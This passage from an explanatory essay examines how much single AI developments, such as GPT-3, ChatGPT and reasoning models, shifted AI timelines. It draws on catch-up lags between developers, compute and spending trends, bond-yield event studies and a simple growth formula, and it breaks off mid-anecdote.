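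Two discoveries can be independent of each other but not of an earlier one, as a more recent pair shows. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each presented a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Neither could have learned the method from the other's report. But four months earlier OpenAI had released o1, a model of the same type, and had said publicly that it used reinforcement learning. The coincidence is good evidence that the world would have had such a method without DeepSeek. Because both companies could have drawn on OpenAI's release, it is poor evidence about what would have happened without OpenAI.

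None of this gives a rate for AI as a whole, because people remember these cases precisely for being multiples.

### Late discoveries and long waits

The opposite of a multiple is a discovery that would have taken decades longer without the person who made it. A decision causes a large shift only if nobody else is close to the same advance and people act on the result. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity meet the first condition but not the second. He presented them in 1865 and three botanists rediscovered them only in 1900, but hardly anyone used his work in between, so genetics might have started at almost the same time without him. The Soviet mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold are better examples, because they built up whole subfields in which American mathematicians did much less.

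People also cite inventions that appeared long after they became possible. In an essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Potter had the AI model Claude estimate how much earlier 166 major inventions could have been made. The safety pin and a lathe for copying irregular shapes seem to have been feasible and useful long before anybody thought of them. Such delays have become rarer. Three quarters of the 60 inventions since 1900 appeared within ten years of when Claude estimated they had become straightforward to make. Potter is not certain that these dates are accurate.

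Even when a discovery was a long time coming, someone else might soon have made it if the discoverer had not. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the American physicist Charles Townes combined them in the early 1950s. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow independently had the same idea at about the same time, and the three shared a Nobel Prize. Something had evidently made the discovery more likely everywhere by then, perhaps the wartime work on radar that had trained physicists in microwaves.

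When multiples are common, someone else would probably have made the advance eventually, but we still don't know when. Merton's list counts each of its 264 multiples as one case, although about a fifth fell within a single year and about a third were spread over ten years or more. Even an 86% chance that someone else would have succeeded is little help in estimating the shift unless we know what period it covers. If it covers the following year, the expected wait is six months, and if it covers the following twenty years, the expected wait is ten years.

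## What does the time rivals take to catch up show?

A catch-up lag is the time between one developer reaching a capability and a rival matching it. It gives a number of months, which a count of independent discoveries does not.

It is tempting to treat the lag as the shift. If a rival matched a model seven months later, it seems that the first developer brought the capability forward by seven months. But the rival could learn from the first model. Suppose the first follower arrives L months after the leader, and the leader's example saved the follower s months. Without the leader, the follower would have needed those s months as well, so

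shift in the first arrival = L + s

If the leader helped its rivals catch up, the lag is only a lower bound on how far the leader shifted the timeline. For example, if rivals caught up in seven months but would have taken six months longer without the leader's help, the shift is 13 months.

When there are several rivals, the one that came second might not have come first without the leader. Suppose our invented lab Heron reaches a capability in January. One rival follows in August, having saved six months with Heron's help, and another follows in November with no help. Without Heron, the first rival would have arrived the following February and the second in November. Heron therefore brought the capability forward by ten months, the smallest value of L + s among the rivals.

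The lag overstates the shift if the leader held its rivals back, in which case s is negative. A leader can do this by hiring a rival's best engineers or taking money that the rival would have received. If Heron's hiring delayed the closest rival by three months, a lag of seven months means a shift of only four.

### The models that followed GPT-3

The best-studied case is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10^23 operations. For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours, mostly in 2022, investigating how other developers obtained similar models. He counted a model as similar if it learned by predicting text, used its whole network for every prediction and took at least 10^23 operations to train. Nine such models came before anyone succeeded in deliberately copying GPT-3,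 though most of the training dates are estimates.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Made public | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | About May 2021 | May 2021 | Perhaps as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | About June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | About July 2021 | October 2021 | Better |
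| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | About July 2021 | October 2021 | Probably as good |
| LaMDA-PT | Google | By September 2021 | September 2021 | Probably worse |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | About September 2021 | December 2021 | Probably as good |
| PaLM | Google | About November 2021 | April 2022 | Much better |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | By March 2022 | March 2022 | Better |

The lag depends on which dates one compares. DeepMind finished training a better model seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but the public didn't learn of it until 19 months after that announcement. GPT-3 had existed for some months before it was announced because OpenAI held the paper back, so the lag between the two finished models is longer than seven months.

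The first successful copy of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came out in May 2022, 23 months after the original. Meta needed only about 78 days to go from starting the project to having a trained model. Most of the 23 months passed before Meta began, so the lag reflects when Meta decided to copy GPT-3 more than how hard it was to copy. The delay also made the job cheaper. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a difference due mainly to Meta's better chips.

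### What held the others back

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful, and that making models larger would improve them so predictably. OpenAI had published evidence of this predictability in January 2020, in a paper on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's performance improves with its size, data and training compute. DeepMind seems to have been paying attention already and surpassed GPT-3 in seven months, while Google took about 18. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model even before OpenAI, but might not have made it a priority.

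Other developers mainly lacked compute and, after that, people who knew how to train very large models. Compute made up about 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 using free compute from a cloud company, but had only enough to train a model about a ninth of the size, which performed worse. One of its main contributors thought there was a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the necessary skills and lacked only compute. Cottier suspected that this estimate was too optimistic, because the team never got to attempt the full-sized model.

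These obstacles affect s. A rich lab that doubts an idea can gain months from seeing it work, while a group that already believes in the idea but can't afford the compute gains very little. The first lab to match a leader is usually rich, so news that something works is often the help that matters most for the shift.

### How much did GPT-3 speed up its rivals?

Cottier's study mostly measured L, how long the other models took. After he published it, a reader replied that they were more interested in s, how far GPT-3's release had moved those projects forward. Cottier answered that s was much harder to estimate because it depends on a counterfactual. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

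Cottier based this on how far GPT-3 exceeded the compute trend of the time, the excitement it caused, and comments from people who had worked on language models. One researcher at an AI safety lab thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. Geoffrey Irving said that DeepMind had begun building larger language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier could not tell how much of the speedup came from the published paper, the later publicity or inside knowledge. The excitement grew most when people began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do on Twitter, after OpenAI had let outsiders use it. This suggests that OpenAI's decision to offer access contributed to the speedup, as well as its decision to publish.

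Adding six months of help to DeepMind's seven-month lag gives a shift of about 13 months in when the first model like GPT-3 arrived, counted from the announcement. Cottier's interval for the amount of help gives a range of eight to 25 months. If Naver would have built its model on the same schedule anyway, the shift would be 12 months, but Cottier was only 50% confident that Naver's model was as good as GPT-3.

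Cottier's own figure was smaller. He estimated that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another developer would have discovered either a model like GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it within about six months. He took this number directly from his estimate of the speedup, s, but the time to discovery should be L + s. Six months may be right for the scaling laws, but for a model like GPT-3 it is hard to reconcile with his own dates, since DeepMind needed seven months even with GPT-3 to learn from.

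The six-month and 13-month figures use different baselines. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and told nobody, the first model of its kind would have existed on the same date, but DeepMind and Google would have built theirs about six months later than they did. If OpenAI had never trained GPT-3, the first such model would have arrived about 13 months later. Neither figure measures the overall shift in AI timelines, because both cover only the arrival of models like GPT-3.

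GPT-3 could also have slowed other developers down. Cottier considered whether one had been about to publish a similar model and held it back to do something more novel. He thought this less than 50% likely, because the more novel work would probably have taken less than six extra months, and none appeared in that time. Microsoft had built the largest language model before GPT-3 and then supplied the computing power for GPT-3. Without OpenAI, it might have used some of that computing power to train a larger model of its own before 2021.

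### Code, data, settings and weights

Seeing that GPT-3 worked seems to have helped the leading labs far more than any files could have. Cottier estimated the effects of publishing four kinds of material:

- **Training code.** If OpenAI had published the code for GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished its model two months sooner (90% interval one to six months), and Meta would have finished OPT-175B two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). EleutherAI would have gained more because it had fewer engineers, most of them working part-time.
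- **Data.** EleutherAI lost about four weeks (one to ten) because it had no large enough dataset, or code for preparing one.
- **Hyperparameters.** These are settings that developers choose before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each error. Publishing all of them saves about 8% (1 to 20%) of the compute needed to copy a model. EleutherAI reused OpenAI's settings, which saved it two weeks according to one part of the study and a month according to another.
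- **Weights.** Weights are the values that a model has learned by the end of training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Cottier expected that wide access to OPT-175B and BLOOM, another open model from 2022, would bring forward progress on particular applications by about half a month (zero to two months), with no significant effect on more basic capabilities.

The leading developers gained little from any of this. By the time others published the weights of models comparable to GPT-3, two years after GPT-3 itself, Google and DeepMind had already built better ones. Cottier was 90% confident that training code published a year or more late speeds up the top developers by no more than a month. Code containing a major new way to save compute would help them more, but he found no strong evidence that this had happened.

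All these figures are rough. Many of Cottier's estimates span a factor of ten, and he warned that he was generalising from a few models of one kind. But the top of his range for code is six months, for a group like EleutherAI. That only matches his central estimate of the time leading labs gained from knowing GPT-3 existed.

### How far behind are rivals now?

Researchers now measure catch-up lags regularly, mostly between open-weight models and closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service.

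| Who is behind whom | Period | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models behind closed ones, cyber capabilities only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models behind US ones | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

All four figures come from Epoch AI, and all but the cyber figure use its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. To turn scores into months, Epoch AI takes the best open model available on a given day and finds the last date on which the best closed model was no better. The lag is the number of days since then. It grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, then drops. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in the period.

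The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as "no better", because the scores are uncertain. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and scored 126. About 14 months later, an open model, DeepSeek-V2, scored 125. Epoch AI counted this as catching up, since a one-point difference could easily be chance. If it had required an equal or higher score, the lag would have kept growing until an open model reached 126. For 2026, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. Requiring a higher score instead raises the average lag from four months to six.

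Epoch AI's estimates of three months for open models and seven for Chinese ones do not show that Chinese developers are four months slower than open developers in general. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, but the estimates differ partly because open models also come from other countries. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 briefly matched the best closed model. Epoch AI also used different methods for the two estimates. For open models, it averaged over the scores they had already reached, which leaves out any lead they had yet to close. For Chinese models, it averaged over days and treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

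The choice of tests affects the estimated lag about as much as the matching rule does. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were about four to six months behind closed models on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are not freely available. Each lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a test, such as 60%, and an open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several such scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them 4.3 months later.

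Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. Questions can end up in the training data, and developers can tune their models to a test they can see. Open developers seem to do more of this, perhaps because they depend more on published scores to attract users. But private tests may exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Closed developers have also had access to some supposedly private questions. No test covers the models that leading labs have built but not released, so the true gap is probably larger than any of these figures.

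### Which lag belongs in the sum?

None of these averages can simply serve as L in an estimate of how much earlier a capability first arrived because of one company, since that company's nearest rival is usually another closed lab, not an open developer. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Epoch AI scores them at 153.5 and 153.7, a difference far too small to be meaningful. The 23-day lag between them was much shorter than the four months by which open models trailed closed ones soon afterward.

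The value of s for that pair depends heavily on the baseline. If Google had not released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI would still have had a comparable model at about the same time, since 23 days is hardly enough to plan and train one in response. Google's release could at most have hurried OpenAI's launch, so the shift was probably a few weeks. If Google had never worked on language models at all, OpenAI would have lacked the Transformer, and s could be years. A short lag therefore suggests that a single release made little difference to when the capability arrived, but it provides very little evidence about what the company contributed over the preceding decade.

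The lags of open models and Chinese developers are more useful for estimating when a capability spreads, but they too are lower bounds on how long followers would take without access to the leaders' models. A developer that trails by four months has had those months to study the leader's product and train its own model on the product's answers. If the leaders stopped releasing their models, the followers might fall further behind, and we can't infer how much further from the current lag.

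### Whom does withholding a model delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that already has a dangerous model and must decide whether to release it. Withholding the model delays people only until they get an adequate substitute, which they might build, steal, buy through an intermediary or download from a foreign developer. Each route succeeds at a constant yearly rate, and the rates add up. Someone with two independent routes, each with a rate of 0.5 a year, waits one year on average. Closing one route doubles the average wait to two years.

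In Commey's main example, withholding a model delays defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it was meant to stop. Those attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, while defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, take 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, a given attacker has a 39% chance of still having no substitute, and a given defender has a 50% chance. Withholding does not delay a state that already has an equivalent model, but it delays casual criminals with no other route for as long as the developer holds out.

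Commey chose these rates for illustration rather than measuring them, and the best policy depends on them. Keeping tight control was best in about 8% of cases when the model used narrow ranges of assumptions, and in 32% when it used wide ones. The model also assumes that people find substitutes independently, whereas a single open release by a rival would supply everyone at once. It covers misuse and defence rather than the arrival of advanced AI, but it shows why a single lag cannot describe everyone affected by a decision.

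OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights of GPT-3 had similarly uneven effects. It did little to stop DeepMind, which had a better model of its own within seven months. Academic researchers, who could not afford to train such a model, waited two years until Meta let them apply for a copy of OPT-175B.

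## Did compute and investment change course after a landmark release?

Catch-up lags compare one developer with another, but an analyst can also compare a release with the trend that preceded it. If compute or spending had been growing steadily for years, extending that trend gives a baseline. The analyst can then measure how far ahead of the baseline a model was when it appeared, or check whether growth sped up afterward.

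### How early was GPT-3?

Ben Cottier, who studied how rivals caught up with GPT-3, also estimated how early the model arrived. He asked when people in the field would have expected a model with that much training compute, based on what they knew just before OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. He estimated this in three ways and averaged the results.

Cottier first used Epoch AI's charts of training compute to estimate when a typical model would reach GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations. Combining several versions of the chart gave June 2022, which would make GPT-3 25 months early. But GPT-3 was one of the most expensive models of its time, and such models usually use more compute than the average trend predicts. He therefore thought June 2022 was probably too late and gave it a weight of only 30%.

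Cottier then adjusted for the fact that models with about ten times the trend's compute were common. Google's chatbot Meena, for instance, used 1.1 × 10^23 operations in January 2020, when the trend stood at about 10^22. He found that the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute in late July 2020, which would make GPT-3 only two months early. He gave this estimate a weight of 50% because it came closest to answering his question.

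The remaining 20% went to the researcher who had told him that GPT-3 probably pushed other labs towards large models about a year early. The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

Cottier rounded this to 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17.

How early GPT-3 was depends mostly on where one draws the line. Raising the line tenfold changed the estimate from 25 months early to two, with the same model and much the same data. Cottier chose the factor of ten by looking at the chart, and he set aside a 2016 Google translation system that had used about 345 times as much compute as the trend. His two dates imply that the trend rose tenfold in about 23 months. At that rate, GPT-3 would have been about 14 months early if he had treated a threefold lead as normal, and about nine months late if he had allowed a thirtyfold lead.

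The interval is also too narrow, and it contains neither of Cottier's two trend estimates. Each of the three estimates had a margin of about ten months either way, but their average has a margin of only six because the calculation assumes that the errors are independent and partly cancel out. Two of the estimates use the same trend, though, and Cottier acknowledged that the interval should probably be wider. If all three estimates were wrong in the same direction, the interval would run from 1 to 21 months.

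Another problem, as Cottier noted, is that the researcher's remark does not directly answer his question. Cottier wanted to know when a model like GPT-3 was due, but the remark is about how much GPT-3 hurried other labs.

Even a perfect trend line would only show how surprising GPT-3 was. The 11 months count as a shift in timelines only if someone else would have built such a model on the date the trend predicts. That is plausible, since Cottier thinks GPT-3 came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to pay for more compute than Google was. The figure is close to the 13 months DeepMind's schedule implies, but the two estimates are not independent, because Cottier used GPT-3's lead over the trend, and the same researcher's remark, to judge how much GPT-3 had helped DeepMind.

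### Spending by the largest cloud companies

People who think that ChatGPT or GPT-4 changed the course of AI often point to capital expenditure (capex), which is company spending on assets that last for years. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* adds up the capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which all run enormous data centres. Their combined capex has grown by about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that growth continued in the first quarter of 2026, when the five companies spent $156.1 billion, close to the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI had projected in February.

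John Dinsdale, an analyst at the market research firm Synergy, told the trade news site CIO Dive that growth had been especially strong since ChatGPT launched and "AI fever took hold". But fast growth after a release marks a change only if growth was slower before. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, published by the investment company Vanguard, shows yearly spending rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $131 billion in 2021 and $159 billion in 2022. The table extends that trend in three ways and compares each with what the companies spent.

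| Expected path after 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Actual spending above this path, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | $159bn | $159bn | $159bn | $334bn |
| 21% a year, as in 2022 | $193bn | $234bn | $284bn | $100bn |
| 28% a year, the average for 2021 and 2022 | $204bn | $261bn | $334bn | $13bn |
| *Actual spending* | *$154bn* | *$241bn* | *$416bn* | |

Estimates differ by a factor of 25 across three reasonable baselines. The last baseline is probably too high, because Amazon was also building warehouses during the pandemic and had no reason to continue at that pace. Still, anyone who attributes the spending boom to ChatGPT has to explain why spending fell by 3% in 2023, the first full year after the launch. By 2025 the companies were spending well above all three baselines, but they were also responding to three years of other models, rising sales and each other's plans.

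Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Purchases of AI chips therefore soared in 2023 even though total capex dipped, which suggests that companies moved money from other projects to AI before they raised their budgets. This surge is the clearest sign of a break soon after ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was not the only cause. The growth came mainly from a much faster Nvidia chip, the H100, which Nvidia had announced in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Nvidia would have sold many H100s even without ChatGPT.

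Estimating how much the extra money shifted AI timelines also requires knowing what the money bought and how soon.

### Training compute stayed on trend

The compute used to train leading models shows no obvious break. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts its growth for notable models at four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. GPT-4 can't be evidence that ChatGPT's release had an effect, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before that release.

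ChatGPT may have increased training compute even though growth stayed on trend. With training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, a developer that keeps up with the trend has to spend about 43 times as much after three years. OpenAI might not have been able to raise that money without a famous product. If so, growth would have slowed without ChatGPT, and the steady trend reflects a speedup relative to that slower path. Google could have kept paying from its advertising profits, but before ChatGPT it had been reluctant to spend that much on a single language model.

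The measurements are also too rough to rule out a shift of several months. Epoch AI's interval for the yearly growth of training compute includes both fourfold and sixfold. After three years, compute growing at the lower rate would be 3.4 times smaller than at the higher rate, and developers would need about nine months at the usual fivefold rate to make up the difference.

### The speedup of 2024

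Measures of what AI can do show a clearer break, but it came later. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and the best model 13 months later scored only about 127. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on the index became 90% faster from April 2024. It also finds a 40% speedup in October 2024 in the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.

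The index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The earlier rate relies partly on pre-2023 scores, which Epoch AI describes as highly uncertain.

The leading explanation is reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* puts progress since then at 14 points a year for reasoning models and six for others. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) attributes recent progress to two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning, and argues that much of the recent growth came from adding reasoning.

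Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using only data up to a certain date, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. It repeated this with later and later cutoff dates. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, a steeper one for reasoning models and a flatter one for other models. However, some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and these have no break that could be attributed to anyone's decision.

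The fourth measure, which uses a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no speedup. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that did show a speedup concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have trained their models hardest. So progress may have sped up mainly in those fields. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speedup could be hard to detect.

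The dates do not quite fit, either. The fitted break, in April 2024, comes five months before the first reasoning model, and the best score in Epoch AI's data had already risen from 127 to 132 by late May. This mismatch may reflect imprecise estimates, since the scores have wide margins of error and a fitted break date can easily be off by a few months. But developers may also have improved their training in some other way that spring.

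A more basic objection is that the apparent speedup could come from how progress is measured. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the distance between two scores on such an index depends on modelling assumptions, so a 15-point gain is not necessarily almost twice as much progress as an eight-point gain. Benchmarks also change in response to the models they test. If the Capabilities Index and the time horizon share this flaw, both could show a speedup without confirming each other.

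If reasoning models caused the break, the choice to examine is OpenAI's decision to develop o1, not its launch of ChatGPT. But the two are hard to separate, because the break came 17 months after ChatGPT's launch, which is about as long as the money and staff it brought in might take to produce better models. A break in a trend shows roughly when something changed, but many things had changed by 2024, so the date alone can't identify the cause.

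### How an event study works

Spending plans take months to change, but the prices of shares and bonds can react within minutes. Economists use this to connect a change to a particular event. An event study compares prices just before and after a dated event, in four steps:

1. **Choose a window.** This is the period around the event over which to measure the change. It has to start early enough to include leaks and end late enough for investors to understand the news, but a long window lets in other news.
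2. **Estimate the expected path.** This is what the price would have done without the event. For a single share, a simple estimate is that it would have moved with the stock market as a whole.
3. **Calculate the abnormal change.** This is the actual change minus the expected one.
4. **Test it.** Repeat the calculation for many ordinary dates. If only two in a hundred give an abnormal change as large as the one around the event, chance is an unlikely explanation.

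DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, a fall of about 17%, which the press attributed to R1 (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1.5% that day, so Nvidia's abnormal change, meaning its change relative to the market, was about −15.5 percentage points. That is far outside Nvidia's ordinary daily movement. But the fall came on the fifth trading day after the release, so a three-day window would have missed it. Analysts should choose the window before they look at the prices, because otherwise they can nearly always find one that contains a large move.

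AI spending kept rising, even though many investors apparently feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reports that Amazon planned to spend $105 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before, and Meta $65 billion, up from $39.2 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, dismissed the idea that cheaper models would reduce overall spending. By the second quarter, capital spending at the largest data-centre operators was 72% higher than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025). Fortune's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) put the total for four companies at about $410 billion in 2025 and possibly more than $700 billion in 2026.

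None of this shows whether R1 sped up AI. Spending might have grown even faster without it. A method that makes AI cheaper to build could bring advanced AI sooner while making Nvidia less valuable, so we can infer little about timelines even from the direction of its share price.

### Bond yields around AI releases

The most thorough event studies of AI releases look at US government bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it until it is repaid, and it rises when the bond's price falls. People who expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them have less reason to save, so either belief should push yields up. Because the bonds have no direct connection with AI companies, a change in yields after a release would suggest that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy.

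In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that yields fell around releases. They measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after, and took the median across releases. To test this result, they drew the same number of random dates 5,000 times and checked how often these gave an equally extreme median. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought they might find growth expectations rising, and was very surprised that yields fell.

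In July 2026 they published a new version of their study with twice as many releases. By then Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, had extended the original to include open-weight models.

| | Andrews and Farboodi, 2025 | Andrews and Farboodi, July 2026 | Björkegren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | 15, from 2023–24 | 30, from November 2022 to December 2025 | 24 closed and 23 open models, from late 2022 to 2025 |
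| Trading days on each side | 15 | 30, and 15 for comparison | 15 |
| Change in long-term yields (100 basis points = 1 percentage point) | Down by more than 10 basis points | Down, by more than 10 basis points for some bonds | 30-year yield down 13–18 after closed releases, up 11–15 after open ones |

In the 2025 version, random dates produced a fall in the 30-year yield as extreme as the one around releases 3.8% of the time, compared with 15% for the 10-year yield. Yields moved about as much around releases as at other times, but more consistently downward. The result was also weaker for 2024 alone than for 2023.

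The larger sample made the short-window result stronger. Over 15 days on each side of a release, random dates matched the fall in the 10-year yield less than 1% of the time. But picking random dates assumes that labs do not time their releases in response to one another, which they may well do. Andrews and Farboodi therefore added a test that keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields backward and forward in time. The shifted histories matched the fall in the 10-year yield 4% of the time with the short window and 19% with the long one. Correcting for the number of bonds they examined raises the short-window figure to 8%, which is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence.

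They also divided the 30 release dates by how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved around each date on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecast moved earlier for 17 dates and later for the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around those 17 dates, as one would expect if bond investors were reacting to news about the speed of AI progress.

Björkegren, however, found that yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases, and that the effect was close to zero when he pooled all 47 models. Yet forecasts of general AI shifted by similar amounts around both kinds of release, and he found no consistent difference between releases that moved the forecasts earlier and those that moved them later. Andrews and Farboodi's results were similar when they added Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models, but Björkegren also included others, such as Alibaba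 and Mistral. The result evidently depends on which releases one counts.

Björkegren also points out that fifteen releases that each lower yields by 10 basis points would together lower them by 1.5 percentage points, when the average long-term yield was only about 4.25%. It is hard to believe that AI releases lowered yields on US government debt that much in two years.

Economists also disagree about what a fall in yields means, and it could reflect expectations of either slower or faster growth. In a standard model of how people save, the July 2026 results imply that an average release lowered the growth investors expect by 0.049 percentage points a year. On the same assumptions, the 2025 results imply about 0.104. Alternatively, investors may have come to think that an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, was less likely. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on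 AI*, by contrast, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) explain similar falls by arguing that AI will raise growth, which will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi reply that insurance against an American default should then have become cheaper around the releases, and they see no strong sign that it did. Other economists suggest that AI enriches wealthy people who save most of what they gain, and that these savings push yields down.

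### Learning that AI is close and bringing it closer

Even if everybody agreed on how to read the yields, they would show only what investors believe, and market prices, like forecasts, can move when the actual timeline hasn't. Suppose forecasters expect some milestone in 2040, then change their forecast to 2037 after a company releases an impressive model. The release may have brought the milestone forward by attracting money and rivals. Or the milestone was always going to arrive in 2037 and the release only revealed this, in which case the forecast moved by three years but the release didn't change the arrival date.

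Prices and forecasts also respond only to surprises. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* explains that investors usually expect a release and trade on it in advance, so the movement on the day shows how the model compared with expectations. A new model can therefore push forecasts later, as happened around 13 of the 30 dates. A company could bring advanced AI forward by releasing a model and still make people expect advanced AI later, because they had expected a better model.

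These studies also cannot isolate the effect of one launch. They average over many releases because other news affects every individual window. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when bond investors were reacting to the bank's failure. Andrews and Farboodi checked that the fall in yields did not depend on any one release, which makes the average more credible but does not provide an estimate for GPT-4 or ChatGPT.

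Averaging works best when there are plenty of ordinary days to compare with, and AI releases now come too close together for that. More than half of the 30 dates fall in 2025. With 30 trading days on each side of every date, the windows contain 1,830 days in total, but the whole period had only about 800 trading days, so the average day falls in about two windows. Regression can divide each day's movement among the releases, but only by assuming that their effects add up.

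In other fields, economists often get around such problems by using a comparison group that the event did not affect. For example, they can compare a state that raised its minimum wage with a neighbouring state that did not. Nobody has found such a group for ChatGPT, which affected all the leading AI developers and the industries that compete with them for investment. If an investor moves $1 billion from biotechnology to AI because of ChatGPT, AI gains $1 billion, but the gap between the two industries changes by $2 billion.

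## How is extra money or a new technique converted into earlier arrival?

An analyst who knew exactly how much extra money a product launch had brought into AI would still have to convert that sum into days or months of earlier arrival. The basic conversion takes a few lines of algebra.

Let an input such as computing power grow exponentially, so that at time t it equals I₀e^(gt). Here g is the continuous growth rate, which is ln 2, or about 0.69 a year, for an input that doubles every year. A milestone arrives when the input reaches some level M, at time ln(M/I₀)/g. If a decision raises the input by a proportion x and keeps it that much higher for good, the milestone arrives when (1 + x)I₀e^(gt) = M. Subtracting the second date from the first gives

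shift = ln(1 + x) / g

Every later milestone arrives earlier by the same amount, which is the time the input would have taken to grow by x on its own. A discovery that multiplies capability overnight also moves every later milestone by an equal amount.

| Yearly growth of the input | Shift from 2% more | Shift from 5% more |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, roughly the pace of the largest cloud companies' spending before ChatGPT | 32 days | 80 days |
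| Twofold | 10 days | 26 days |
| 4.5-fold, roughly the pace of training compute | 5 days | 12 days |

A boost is worth less in a fast-growing field, because the field would soon have reached the higher level anyway.

### The argument over ChatGPT

In early 2023, Paul Christiano was defending his work on human feedback when Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, challenged him about ChatGPT. Habryka guessed that its launch had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. This estimate is separate from the $10 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. Christiano doubted the figure until he learned that Habryka defined AI investment broadly enough to put the 2023 total at $200–500 billion, most of it possibly inside large companies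 such as Google and Microsoft.

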